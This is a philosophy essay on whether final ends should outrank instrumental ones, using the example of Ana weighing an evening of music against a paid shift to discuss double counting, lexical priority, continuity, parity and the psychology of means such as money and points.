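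The weights must also be non-redundant because basic reasons can overlap. That an action would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain may both be basic reasons against it, but the second already includes the first. Tucker compares this to weighing a phone. If we add the weight of the top 60% to the weight of the bottom 60%, we have to subtract the weight of the middle 20%, which we counted twice.

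Two means to the same end can overlap in this way. Suppose working would raise the chance of the visit from 0.3 to 0.8, and selling the bicycle would raise it from 0.3 to 0.6. If Ana adds both increases to the original 0.3, she gets a probability of 1.1, which is impossible. Separately, working would be worth 10 and selling the bicycle 6. If doing both would raise the chance to 0.85, they are worth 11 together (0.55 × 20), so once she has decided to work, selling the bicycle adds only 1.

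A total can also be lower than the sum of its parts when the parts don't overlap. In another of Tucker's examples, a benefit to Bert has weight 10 if only Bert can benefit, and a benefit to Ernie has weight 10 if only Ernie can. Together the two benefits have weight 18, although neither is part of the other. Tucker suggests that each benefit reduces the weight of the other to 9. Ana might similarly find a second visit in the same month less valuable than the first, but she should still count both.

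### Value that comes from elsewhere

Pruss gives several puzzles about derivative value, which a thing has because of the value of something else, though not necessarily as a means to it. In one, an unskilled sculptor makes a gold statue worth exactly as much as the gold in it. The statue is very valuable, but making it added almost no value to the world, and melting it down would do no harm.

Similarly, dissolving a committee of ten is not necessarily worse than dissolving a committee of five. Pruss compares this to mass. Someone who makes a statue from ten pounds of gold has made a ten-pound object but not added ten pounds to the world.

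The statue is worth no less than its gold, even though all of its value is derivative. Likewise, the money's strength is derivative. As with the borrowed ten-pound note, this is a reason not to add it to the visit's strength, but not a reason to reduce it.

Pruss's puzzle about friendship is harder. Two people are drowning, one with no friends and the other with ten. Pruss thinks there might be an extra reason to save the one with friends, but doubts that it would grow in proportion to the number of friends. A person with a thousand friends need not have a much stronger claim than a person with a hundred.

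A rescuer who cares about the drowning person's friends should count the grief each of them would feel, because one person's grief is not part of another's. But the friends also care about the drowning person's survival for that person's own sake. If the rescuer has already counted the value of the person's life, adding it again for every friend would be double counting. Pruss notes that love may complicate this, because it may create new value that doesn't come from the beloved alone.

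Pruss adds that such cases are a problem for simple theories on which we should maximise the total value of everything. If a theory assigns value to both statues and gold, it has to avoid counting the gold twice. Ana's task is easier because she needs to add up only the things she wants for their own sake.

### Keeney's method

Decision analysts help people and organisations make complicated choices, and they have a procedure for avoiding double counting. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve fundamental ones. The procedure has four main steps:

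1. List everything that matters in the decision, and write each item as an objective, such as avoiding pollution of an aquifer.
2. Ask why each objective matters.
3. Draw a network that connects each means objective to the objectives it serves.
4. Score the options on the fundamental objectives only.

For the second step, Thompson and Colvin's training slides *Objectives* (2025) advise wildlife managers to keep asking "Why is that important?" until the answer is something like "just because".

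Keeney applies the method to an oil pipeline. Following safety procedures helps ensure good construction, which helps prevent accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths, less damage to the environment and fewer interruptions to the pipeline, which reduces repair costs and increases revenue. If the company scored safety procedures, construction, accidents and deaths separately, it would count the same lives four times. Keeney would have the company score only the deaths, the environmental damage, the costs and the revenue.

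The means objectives are still useful for inventing options. Keeney recommends taking each objective in turn, including the means, and asking what would improve it. Thinking about the fare might remind Ana that she could sell her bicycle, even though she doesn't score the fare separately in her final scoring.

Keeney's 1992 book, also titled *Value-Focused Thinking*, distinguishes the network of means and ends from a hierarchy that breaks fundamental objectives into parts. Reducing the number of children who die in car accidents is part of reducing the number of people who die in them, not a means to it. But an analyst who scored both would still count the children twice.

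Which objectives count as fundamental depends partly on the decision. In another of the book's examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency might aim to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the gas's concentration in the air, people's exposure to it or its effects on their health. The broader the objective, the more ways the agency has to achieve it. Open Education Alberta similarly notes that the means in one plan may be the ends of a lower-level plan.

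So a fundamental objective in Keeney's sense need not be a final end. If Ana is choosing between two shifts that differ only in pay, she can treat earning money as her fundamental objective. This does no harm because she isn't also scoring the visit. But to compare a shift with the music, she has to consider what the money is for.

Health researchers have used the method too. In *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, Wyss, Inauen and colleagues (2025) consulted seven women, nine midwives and five obstetricians in Switzerland. They asked why each goal mattered, drew a means-ends network and identified eight fundamental goals, including low complication rates, a positive experience of care, low use of resources and low direct costs. Anyone scoring options on this list would still need to check for overlap. If using fewer resources mattered only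 because it saved money, it should not be scored alongside costs.

Data can help to find overlapping objectives, but can't prove that they overlap. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, suggest looking for objectives on which the same options tend to do well. This may happen because the objectives overlap, as the ecological quality of a lake overlaps with its water quality, or because one is a means to the other, as when less phosphorus in a lake prevents excessive growth of algae. But the objectives may also have a common cause. Poor sewer maintenance, for example, can lead to both polluted groundwater and broken pipes. If people care about each of these for its own sake, an analyst should count both, however closely they are correlated.

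Removing items from a list can also go too far, because a final end that is missing from the list gets no weight in the decision. Thompson and Colvin report a study by Bond and colleagues in which MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a programme. They named 7.4 on average, then recognised another 7.6 on a master list. On average, four of the objectives they had missed were among their ten most important. Before Ana crosses out "money" because she has already counted the visit, she should make sure that none of it would go towards anything else she wants.

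### When a means can stand in for its end

Sometimes people can't observe the end they care about, so they measure a means instead. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines a proxy attribute as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. For instance, wildlife managers who want to preserve a species' genetic diversity might measure how much of its natural range they have protected. Ambulance services often measure how quickly they reach patients, because response times are easier to obtain than survival rates.

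A proxy can be used without double counting if it replaces the end. An ambulance service may score response times or survival, but if it scores both, it will count some of the same lives twice. If the service has another reason to care about speed, such as sparing patients pain while they wait, it should score that pain separately and give it only the weight it deserves.

A proxy should get its weight from the end it represents. Suppose Ana can't estimate the chance of the visit directly, but knows that every £10 she saves raises it by about 0.1. Since the visit has strength 20, each £10 is worth 2, and a shift that pays £40 is worth 8. She shouldn't weigh the £40 by how much she likes having it, because that might reflect the appeal of cash itself rather than its use. If the fare is only £40, she should give no weight to a further £10.

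The measure also has to be good enough for the options under consideration. In a model of ambulance services in Hanover County, Virginia, placing ambulances to reach as many patients as possible within seven or eight minutes also maximised survival. Thresholds of nine or ten minutes gave more equal outcomes and improved survival in rural areas. A service that picks a threshold for convenience may therefore be favouring some patients over others without realising it. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, warn that people usually give too little thought to choosing a measure.

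People often begin with a list of features that someone else has chosen. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes a two-step way of handling such a list. The decision maker first works out which objectives she really cares about and uses the listed features to predict how well each option would achieve them. She then weighs those objectives instead of the features. If Ana were comparing jobs by their hourly pay, overtime rate and travel allowance, she could use all three to predict how likely she was to afford the visit, and then count the visit once.

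### Means that serve unknown ends

One might object that some means deserve weight of their own. Money, health and education are useful for many things, and people can't list in advance everything they will use them for. If Ana counts only the ends she can name, she will undervalue her wage. Aristotle also says that what is always or usually useful is more desirable, so he ranks justice and temperance above courage, which is useful only at times.

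The objection is right that unknown ends matter, but they should be counted in the estimate of derived strength, as the choice between two trips was. Suppose the shift is worth 8 to Ana because of the visit. She also sees a 0.2 chance that the visit will fall through for reasons unrelated to money, leaving her wage free for something she can't yet name. Judging by how she has used spare money before, she expects that use to be worth about 15. It therefore adds 3 (0.2 × 15), so the shift is worth 11 and she should work rather than play music. If she then added another 3 because money is flexible, she would be counting the unknown use twice.

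Aristotle's rule depends only on how often a thing is useful, whereas derived strength also depends on how much it helps. A fire extinguisher is useful far less often than a corkscrew, but it may be worth more.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can estimate the unknown uses precisely, so an analyst may have good reason to score flexibility separately. In a Swiss wastewater decision that Marttunen and colleagues discuss, analysts scored the options on how easily engineers could later extend or dismantle the system. Nobody knows exactly what the region will need in several decades, so flexibility is a reasonable proxy for meeting those needs. Its weight should cover only the needs that the other objectives leave out. If the analysts had already given an option credit for coping with a larger population, they should not give it the same credit again for being easy to extend.

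## Ranking ends by kind as well as by strength

Once Ana counts each final end only once, she has one total for the music and one for the shift. If the totals are equal, nothing requires her to prefer the music. But a defender of the priority thesis might argue that even a somewhat weaker final end outranks an instrumental end. A good argument for this would rescue the thesis, because final ends would then also outrank instrumental ends of equal strength.

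### Four rules for combining kind and strength

Let d be the strength that an option gets from the final ends it serves directly, and m the derived strength of the means it provides. The music has d = 10 and m = 0, while the shift has d = 0 and m = 10. Ana could combine the two numbers in four ways:

1. If being final has no effect, she chooses the option with the higher total, d + m, and may choose either option when the totals are equal.
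2. If being final is a tie-breaker, she chooses the option with the higher total, and when the totals are equal she chooses the one with the higher d.
3. If being final earns a fixed bonus, she increases d by a set percentage before adding. With a bonus of 20%, she compares 1.2d + m.
4. If final ends have lexical priority, she chooses the option with the higher d and looks at m only when d is the same for both.

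The rules disagree once the shift is stronger than the music. Suppose the visit is impossible without the wage, and better pay would raise the chance that the shift makes the visit possible from 0.5 to 0.99. The visit has strength 20, so the shift's strength would rise from 10 to 19.8.

| Strength of the shift | No effect | Tie-breaker | 20% bonus | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Either | Music | Music | Music |
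| 10.2 | Work | Work | Music | Music |
| 12 | Work | Work | Either | Music |
| 14 | Work | Work | Work | Music |
| 19.8 | Work | Work | Work | Music |

The tie-breaker stops favoring the music at any increase, and the bonus does so above 12, but lexical priority always favors it. In the last row, under lexical priority, Ana gives up an almost certain visit, which she wants twice as much as the music, for one evening of playing.

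### What a bonus costs

The 20% bonus breaks the tie only if Ana limits it to final ends that she serves directly. If she gave it to every final end, the visit would get it too, and its strength would rise from 20 to 24. A shift that raised the chance of the visit by 0.5 would then have strength 12, the same as the music with its bonus, and the options would tie again.

Suppose Ana can either play her guitar tonight on old strings, which she wants at strength 10, or spend the evening fitting new ones. She finds fitting strings dull, but it would guarantee her a better session tomorrow, which she wants at strength 11. She can have only one of the sessions. With the bonus, playing tonight scores 12 and fitting the strings scores 11, so she plays tonight and gets 10 when she could have had 11. Both figures include only what she wants for its own sake. If she faced this choice fifty times, she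 would end up with 500 instead of 550. She would lose less with a smaller bonus, but even a 1% bonus would lead her to choose a session worth 10 over a guaranteed means to one worth 10.05.

The bonus can also make her undo her plans. Suppose she decides on Monday how to spend Tuesday evening. Nothing she can do on Monday serves either session directly, so she compares 10 with 11 and orders the new strings. By Tuesday evening she can play at once, and playing now scores 12. Returning the strings would cost her money worth 0.5, but 11.5 is still more than 11, so she returns them and plays. She ends up with 9.5, less than if she had kept to her plan or never ordered the strings.

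She could avoid the reversal by giving the bonus to anything she will eventually do for its own sake. The two sessions would then score 12 and 13.2, and she would fit the strings. But the bonus would no longer favour the session she can have immediately, because both sessions would get it.

### Never investing in means

Lexical priority has a more drastic effect. Suppose Ana's guitar is out of tune. Tuning it is only a means, and she could instead hum a song she likes at strength 0.1. Lexical priority requires her to hum. When the song ends she can hum another, and the same reasoning applies. If she hums twenty songs in an evening, she has enjoyed humming worth 2 and missed music worth 10.

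More generally, an agent who follows this rule never takes preparatory steps while any direct satisfaction is available. For example, she won't cook while there is a biscuit in the cupboard. Since some small pleasure is nearly always available, she will rarely get anything that takes preparation, however much she wants it for its own sake.

A defender could reply that Ana should compare whole plans. Tuning the guitar and then playing it is a plan that includes 10 units of direct satisfaction, so it beats an evening of humming. But working and then visiting her sister is also a plan. If she counts the visit, weighted by its probability, then d already includes everything that gave the shift its strength, and m has nothing left to measure. Lexical priority then ranks the options exactly as the no-effect rule does. The defender therefore needs a reason to let plans include tuning but not working,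 and the difference between final and instrumental ends doesn't provide one, because tuning and working are both means.

### Lexicographic preference and continuity

The name "lexical" comes from the way dictionaries order words, by the first letter at which they differ. Blume and colleagues define the same order for lists of numbers in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*. One list ranks above another if it has the higher number at the first place where they differ. Under lexical priority, the music has the list (10, 0) and the best-paid shift has (0, 19.8). The music ranks higher because 10 is greater than 0, and the 19.8 is irrelevant.

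Standard expected utility theory instead gives each option a single number. It can do so partly because of an assumption called continuity, or the Archimedean axiom. Suppose an agent prefers p to q and q to r. As Marginal Revolution's *The Archimedean axiom* (2011) sets it out, the axiom has two parts:

- Some gamble between p and r is better than q. If the chance of p is high enough, the agent will risk getting r.
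- Some gamble between p and r is worse than q. If the chance of p is low enough, she would rather have q for certain.

The first part implies that people will accept a very small chance of something very bad for a benefit, as they do whenever they drive to a concert.

Lexical priority violates the second part. Let p be the music, q the shift at strength 19.8 and r an evening spent staring at the wall. Suppose Ana's guitar is at a repair shop, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the shop will return it tonight, but only if she is at home. Waiting for it has a d of 0.00001, and the shift has a d of 0. Lexical priority therefore requires her to wait, even though she will almost certainly spend the evening staring at the wall and could have made the visit almost certain by working the shift.

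The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that, without continuity, the utilities in expected utility theory become lists of numbers in lexicographic order, and the lists can be of any length (as restated in Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman's *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2025). Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a simpler derivation and traces the hierarchy to the gaps between options. Under Hausner's other axioms, these gaps fall into classes that correspond to levels of the hierarchy. If Ana followed lexical priority, the gap between a good song and a bad one would belong to a higher class than the gap between a high wage and a low one.

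So lexical preferences can be consistent, and Ana could rank every gamble without contradicting herself. The objection to her ranking concerns what she would have to give up by following it.

The tie-breaker also violates continuity, though it looks like the mildest way of favouring final ends. It uses the list (d + m, d), which is (10, 10) for the music and (10, 0) for a shift of equal strength, so Ana must prefer the music. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that a broken string will stop her from playing, the music's total falls to 9.99999 and she must go to work. No gamble between the music and the wall is better than the shift, so the tie-breaker violates the first part of the axiom. Anyone who thinks that rationality requires continuity must therefore reject the priority thesis in this form. Continuity is open to dispute, but it is odd that Ana must prefer the music and yet must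 not take even the slightest risk to get it. The other two rules satisfy the axiom because each gives every option a single number.

### Small chances of something higher

The repair shop is one case of a general problem. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what follows from views on which some reasons outweigh any quantity of a lesser good when an agent isn't sure that the higher reason applies. He imagines a donor choosing between an art school and a charity that would greatly help many people whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. On that view, the donor should choose the art school if the gift is certain to produce a masterpiece. But no gift is certain to, and Huemer finds only three natural ways to deal with the uncertainty.

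If the donor let any chance of a masterpiece decide where the money goes, art would absorb all charitable giving, because almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training. If the donor gave masterpieces priority only when they were certain, the priority would never apply. Ana would face the same difficulty, since even an evening at home with a guitar is never quite certain to go as planned.

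The remaining possibility is that the priority applies only above some threshold, such as a 0.1 chance of a masterpiece. Suppose the donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to carry on. Each has a 0.09 chance of producing a masterpiece if the donor helps. Each gift considered separately falls below the threshold, so the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is about 0.17 (1 − 0.91²), so the donor should support both. The threshold therefore implies that each gift is mistaken, whether or not the donor makes the other, but that making both is right.

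A defender might apply the threshold only to whole sequences of actions. Huemer replies that this would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to impose more than a certain risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that limit. Over millions of trials, the combined risk will still exceed the limit. Similarly, if Ana had a 0.001 chance of playing on each evening that she waited at home, her chance of playing at least once in a year would be about 0.31, so a threshold of 0.1 would require her to spend the year waiting.

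Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight. A reason that would have weight W if it certainly applied has weight p × W if it applies with probability p. Derived strength is calculated by the same multiplication. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), however, argues that theories with lexical priorities can offer satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Even if that is right about saving lives, a defender of the priority thesis would still have to show that playing music has the same kind of priority over earning a fare that saving a life has over trivial pleasures.

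### Higher pleasures and discontinuities

The best-known argument for ranking some goods above others by kind is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Earlier utilitarians had preferred mental pleasures to bodily ones mainly because they last longer, cost less and are safer. Mill accepts these reasons but thinks mental pleasures are also better simply as pleasures.

Mill tests whether one pleasure is higher in quality than another by asking people who know both well and can appreciate both. It is higher if they prefer it even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". Mill knows that such people sometimes choose the lower pleasure, which he explains by weakness or by their having lost the capacity for higher pleasures because they had no chance to exercise it.

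Both of the pleasures in Mill's test are final ends. On his view, only pleasure and the absence of pain are worth wanting for their own sake, and other things are worth wanting because they contain pleasure or help to produce it or prevent pain. His ranking therefore doesn't put final ends above instrumental ones, and it can favour a means to a higher pleasure over a lower pleasure. If Ana could spend tonight taking a hot bath or working to pay for a poetry course, and poetry is a higher pleasure than bathing, Mill's ranking supports working. One of his examples of weakness is a person who pursues sensual pleasures at the expense of health, choosing "the nearer good" while knowing that it is less valuable. An agent who gives lexical priority to direct satisfaction makes the same choice on principle.

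James Griffin distinguishes two ways one value might outrank another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, A trumps B if any amount of A, however small, is more valuable than any amount of B. There is a discontinuity between them if, for example, *enough* of A outranks any amount of B. Griffin finds it plausible that fifty years of life with friendship, understanding and beauty would outrank any number of years barely worth living.

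This need not mean that the better life is infinitely valuable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) point out in *Value Superiority* that further amounts of a lesser good may add less and less value. Suppose the first song on the radio is worth 1 to Ana, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on. The total never reaches 2 however many she hears, so a concert worth 3 outranks any number of songs.

Griffin did not want discontinuity to depend on diminishing value, and that makes his position hard to maintain. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that discontinuity turns into trumping if replacing part of a collection with something at least as good never makes the collection worse. Suppose Ana thinks that three concerts outrank any number of songs, but that 100 songs are at least as good as one concert. The proof replaces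 the concerts one at a time:

1. She starts with three concerts and replaces one of them with 100 songs. The result is at least as good as what she had.
2. She replaces the second concert with another 100 songs, and then the third. Neither change makes things worse.
3. She now has 300 songs, which must be at least as good as three concerts. But she thought that three concerts outranked any number of songs.

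Ana must therefore say either that one concert outranks any number of songs, or that the value of 100 songs depends on what else she has. The second answer seems reasonable for songs, since people tire of them.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz identify another problem. Suppose one kind of good outranks another in either of Griffin's ways, and a long series of goods, each slightly worse than the last, leads from the first kind to the second. Then somewhere in the series, enough of one good outranks any amount of the next, although it is only marginally better. A ranking of final ends above instrumental ones would face this problem because some ends are mixed. Imagine a series of evening jobs, each slightly less enjoyable than the last, from one that Ana loves and would do unpaid to one that she does only for the money. At some point, enough evenings at one job would have to outrank any number of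 evenings at the next, slightly less enjoyable one.

Griffin's examples, like Mill's, compare things that people want for their own sake. But many people would say that no amount of money could make up for losing a friend, which sounds like a discontinuity between a final end and an instrumental one. Derived strength can explain this without any ranking by kind, because money is worth only what it can bring about. If everything that money could get for Ana is worth at most 500, and a friendship is worth 600, no sum of money will outweigh the friendship.

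The same reasoning can rank an instrumental end above a final one. Suppose a diabetic man needs tonight's wage to buy insulin, and thinks that years of life with his family outrank any number of evenings watching television. If the wage is certain to secure those years and nothing else will, it outranks those evenings too. A means can inherit the higher rank of the end it serves, so ranking ends by kind can favor an instrumental end as easily as a final one.

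### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Cato's proof assumes that of any two collections, one is at least as good as the other. Chang (2002) denies this in *The Possibility of Parity*. Most philosophers assume that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good, but Chang argues that they can instead be "on a par".

Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. Now suppose a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first. If the coffee and the first tea were equally good, the more fragrant tea would also have to taste better than the coffee, but it may not. In that case, the coffee is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the first tea. Someone might object that one of them is better and you just can't tell which. Chang replies that this is hard to believe about how two drinks taste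 to you, though it is more plausible about careers.

This argument leaves open whether we can compare the drinks. To show that we sometimes can in such cases, Chang imagines a series of artists from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so we can compare those two. A small change in one respect shouldn't make a comparison impossible, so if we go back up the series one step at a time, we should still be able to compare Mozart with Michelangelo, even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

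Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. If "comparable" is vague, the argument probably fails for the same reason. Elson thinks that if the word is precise, the argument either assumes its conclusion or will not persuade anyone who doubts it. The coffee and tea example still shows that some choices are not exact ties, whether we call the drinks on a par or incomparable.

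Ana can use a small improvement to one option to test whether the two are exactly tied. If a pay rise increases the chance of the visit by 0.01, the shift's strength rises from 10 to 10.2. If the options were tied before, she should now prefer to work. If she still finds neither evening better, the options were never equally strong and the priority thesis did not apply to them. She can't fix this by giving the visit a range of values, such as 16 to 24, because Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that such ranges can't represent parity.

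A defender could extend the tie-breaker to options on a par, and there is some reason to have a rule for them. Without one, Ana might swap two hours of music for the shift, and then the shift for an hour and fifty minutes of music, because the shift is on a par with both. She would have lost ten minutes of playing and gained nothing. A rule of always choosing the final end would prevent this, but so would a rule of always choosing the means, or remembering what she started with. So parity gives her a reason to be consistent, but no reason to favour either kind of end.

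Chang also doubts that there are many discontinuities between kinds of goods. The usual examples tend to fail when we compare a very poor instance of the supposedly higher kind with an excellent instance of the other. Lexical priority for final ends fails this test badly, because it would rank a single out-of-tune chord that Ana very slightly enjoys above a wage that made the visit almost certain.

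### Specifying the ends

Sometimes an agent has no scale for comparing her ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurable values, David Wiggins describes values that have no general rate of exchange across all the situations in which they conflict. Ana may have no idea how many evenings of music a visit is worth. The first three rules would not help her then, because each compares totals. Lexical priority would still favor playing music, but only because it gives no weight to how much she wants the visit.

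Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, describes another way to reason about such conflicts, in which an agent makes her ends more specific. This differs from both deducing an action from a rule and looking for means to an end. She can do this because her initial ends are not absolute. For example, someone who wants to keep her promises need not be committed to keeping every promise in every conceivable situation.

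Suppose Ana wants to keep up her music and be close to her sister. If the first end meant playing on every free evening, and the second meant taking every chance to see her sister, she could not avoid acting against one of them tonight. She might specify them as follows:

1. She asks what keeping up her music involves. She wants to play well enough to perform with friends, which takes practice on most evenings but not on all of them, and she has already played four times this week.
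2. She asks what being close to her sister involves. What matters most to her is being there when her sister needs her. Her sister has an operation next month and has asked her to come, and tonight is Ana's last chance to earn the fare.
3. She restates the first end as playing on most free evenings, except when this would keep her from her sister at an important time.
4. She checks the new version against her other ends. It fits with her wish to be a reliable friend, and with her decision last year to miss a rehearsal so that she could drive a neighbour to hospital.

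The conflict is gone, because missing tonight's practice doesn't go against her music as she now understands it. She goes to work without having decided how many evenings of music the visit is worth. If this were one of several ordinary visits planned for the year, and tonight were her last practice before a recital, the same method could lead her to skip the shift and practice. The answer depends on what she cares about in each end. The shift is only a means to the visit, but that doesn't count against working it.

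One worry is that Ana could specify her ends to suit whatever she felt like doing. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, which draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, answers that she should choose the specification that best fits all her ends, which is why the fourth step matters. An exception for evenings when she felt lazy would have fitted badly with her wish to perform.

Another worry is that fitting ends together is just a way of weighing them, since Ana judged that her sister's operation mattered more than one practice. Henry Sidgwick held that rational choice requires a common measure. According to Garver's review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Richardson replies that our firmest judgments about what is good are often concrete. Ana can be sure that she should be with her sister for the operation without knowing how much her sister matters in general relative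 to the guitar.

This is a good reply to Sidgwick, but it doesn't show that specification can settle everything. Critics in medical ethics argue that people sometimes still have to weigh considerations against each other, and they seem to be right. If the operation and the recital fell on the same day, Ana might find two specifications that fitted her other ends equally well. She would then have to judge directly which mattered more, or accept that she could reasonably choose either.

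Specification also affects instrumental ends, but only through the final ends they serve. Once Ana knows that she wants to be at the operation, "earn some money" becomes "earn the fare before the operation". A better-paid shift that paid her a week too late would earn her more money but wouldn't get her the fare in time.

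## Checking that instrumental ends still serve their purpose

Ana may go on wanting a wage even if it will arrive after the operation. Her calculations depend on her knowing what the money will do for her tonight, but she probably doesn't work this out each time her employer rings. She worked it out once and has simply wanted extra shifts since then.

### Why people store instrumental ends

Storing an instrumental end saves effort. A cook decides to make a lasagne because she wants a good evening with friends, and once she is in the shop, she only has to think about the ingredients. If she reconsidered the value of friendship before picking up each onion, shopping would take much longer.

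A stored means can also serve as a proxy for a final end that is hard to measure, as response times do for survival. In *Means and Ends*, Gloor (2015) advises dropping such a proxy if it is no longer correlated with the end.

People may keep a stored end after it has lost its purpose, like the man who still wanted to visit CoffeeWorld after hearing that the coffee was awful. They may also base new plans on it. Suppose a man wants happiness for its own sake and wants money only because he thinks it would make him happier. Over the years he gets used to making plans with money as the goal. When he hears of a miserable job that pays well, he takes it for the money.

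Suppose he wants happiness at strength 100. He once estimated that a high salary would raise his chance of being happy by 0.1, so he has wanted a high salary at strength 10 ever since. The job is certain to bring the salary, so if he reasons from the stored figure, the job also has strength 10. But the work itself would lower his chance of being happy by 0.3. If he reasons from happiness, the job has strength −20 (100 × (0.1 − 0.3)), and he should turn it down even if he has no other offer.

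Each of his steps looks sensible. The job is a means to money, and money, other things being equal, is a means to happiness. But something that serves a means doesn't always serve the end, because it can damage the end in some other way.

One rule for avoiding this mistake further limits the requirement to desire the means to one's ends, so that only ultimate desires, which are desires for final ends, can require instrumental desires. The man's desire for happiness can therefore require him to desire money, but his desire for money can't require him to desire the job. His desire for happiness can't require this either, because the job isn't a means to happiness.

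A looser rule would require people to desire the means to anything they desire, including things they want only as means. The two rules usually give the same result. Under either rule, the cook has to want onions, because onions help bring about both the lasagne and the evening with friends. The rules differ only when something wanted as a means no longer serves the final end. Under the looser rule, the man would then have a reason to call himself irrational for refusing a job that would make him miserable.

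The stricter rule still lets people plan from stored ends. A shopper who can't remember why she wanted milk should probably buy it, since finding it on her list is good evidence that it serves something she cares about. But if the milk turns out to serve nothing she wants for its own sake, she wasn't required to want it just because it was on her list. The formula for derived strength has the same consequence, because every term in it begins with a final end.

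This rule gives final ends priority only in explanation. Ana can't use it to decide whether the music should take priority over the visit, which she is pursuing through a shift.

### Points that buy ice cream

Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, define a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. A medium has no value in itself, but people can exchange it for something they want. The researchers found that adding a medium to a choice can change which option people take, even though it doesn't change what each option finally gets them.

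*Medium maximization*, as summarized on AcaWiki, describes an experiment with two groups of students. Students in one group could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the six-minute task, as one would expect if most people prefer vanilla and nobody wants to work longer. In the other group, the short task earned 60 points and the long one earned 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but they needed 100 for pistachio. More than half chose the long task and took the pistachio.

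Suppose a student can work six minutes for 60 points, which get her vanilla ice cream, or seven minutes for 100 points, which get her pistachio. She wants vanilla at strength 10 and pistachio at 8, and she subtracts 0.5 for each minute of work. The short task is then worth 7 to her and the long one 4.5. If she also gives each point a strength of 0.1, the short task rises to 13 and the long one to 14.5, so she works longer for an ice cream she likes less. This is double counting, since the points are worth only what she can get for them.

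Some of the students who chose pistachio may not have made a mistake. About a quarter chose it when no points were involved, presumably because they like it. Others may have taken its higher point value as a sign that it was better, which is a reasonable inference from prices in a shop. But students already know what vanilla and pistachio taste like, so many of them were probably just drawn to the larger number.

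Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. They also describe an illusion of certainty, in which a medium makes an uncertain option look certain. Ana's wage is an example, because she is sure to receive it but may never make the visit. The third is an illusion of linearity, in which diminishing returns look steady, as they might to Ana if she kept saving after she had the fare. Spiller and Ariely (2020) describe the general pattern as a focus on the medium beyond its consequences for what people finally consume.

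A higher rate of pay can mislead people even when money is all they want. *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, by Fishbach and Woolley, describes a study in which some participants chose between rating photos of cute animals for $0.30 a minute and counting letters in words for $0.40 a minute. About half chose the letters. The researchers assigned other participants to one of the two tasks, and those who rated photos worked longer and earned more in total.

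### Deadlines that don't matter

Urgency can also make a means more attractive than it should be. People often have good reasons to do an urgent task before an important one. The important task may be harder, the reward for the urgent one may be more certain, or there may be time for both if the urgent one comes first. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments on whether people favour urgent tasks even without such reasons.

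*Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants could do only one of two identical tasks. One was labelled urgent and paid 12 cents, and the other paid 16 cents. Both deadlines left plenty of time to finish, yet many people chose the urgent task. According to Government Executive (2018), the tasks were short chores such as typing captchas backwards, and doing one didn't unlock any further paid work. Participants therefore had no reason to think the urgent task offered a hidden benefit, and those who chose it gave up 4 cents without gaining anything.

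One explanation is that urgency makes people uncomfortable, and the discomfort distracts them from the payoffs. Two further findings fit this explanation. Government Executive reports that people chose better when the researchers reminded them of the payoffs, and Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the effect was stronger among people who thought of themselves as busy.

People can also give urgency too little weight. Wu ran two experiments with a game in which participants ordered tasks that had different deadlines and were worth different numbers of points. Those who planned the whole order in advance did almost as well as possible. Those who picked one task at a time tended to give too much weight to the tasks' value and too little to their deadlines, so they earned fewer points.

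This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because deadlines in the game affected how many points a player could earn, while the deadlines on the 12-cent task made no difference. It does suggest that always ignoring what feels urgent would be a mistake. If Ana's employer needs an answer by six o'clock, she should ask what she would lose by missing the deadline.

### When a means feels like an end

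The pull of a means also depends on how closely people associate it with its end. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, call this association means-ends fusion. An activity is intrinsically motivated, on their account, to the extent that people experience it as its own end. They propose that four things strengthen the association:

- The activity and the goal have often occurred together.
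- The activity serves that goal and no other, and nothing else serves the goal.
- The activity resembles the goal.
- The goal follows quickly.

Fishbach and Woolley paid people to read an excerpt from a book. Some expected the payment immediately and others in a month. Those who expected it immediately enjoyed the reading more and were more likely to continue the book in their free time. A month's delay makes little difference to what a small payment can buy, so the payment's value can't explain the difference in enjoyment.

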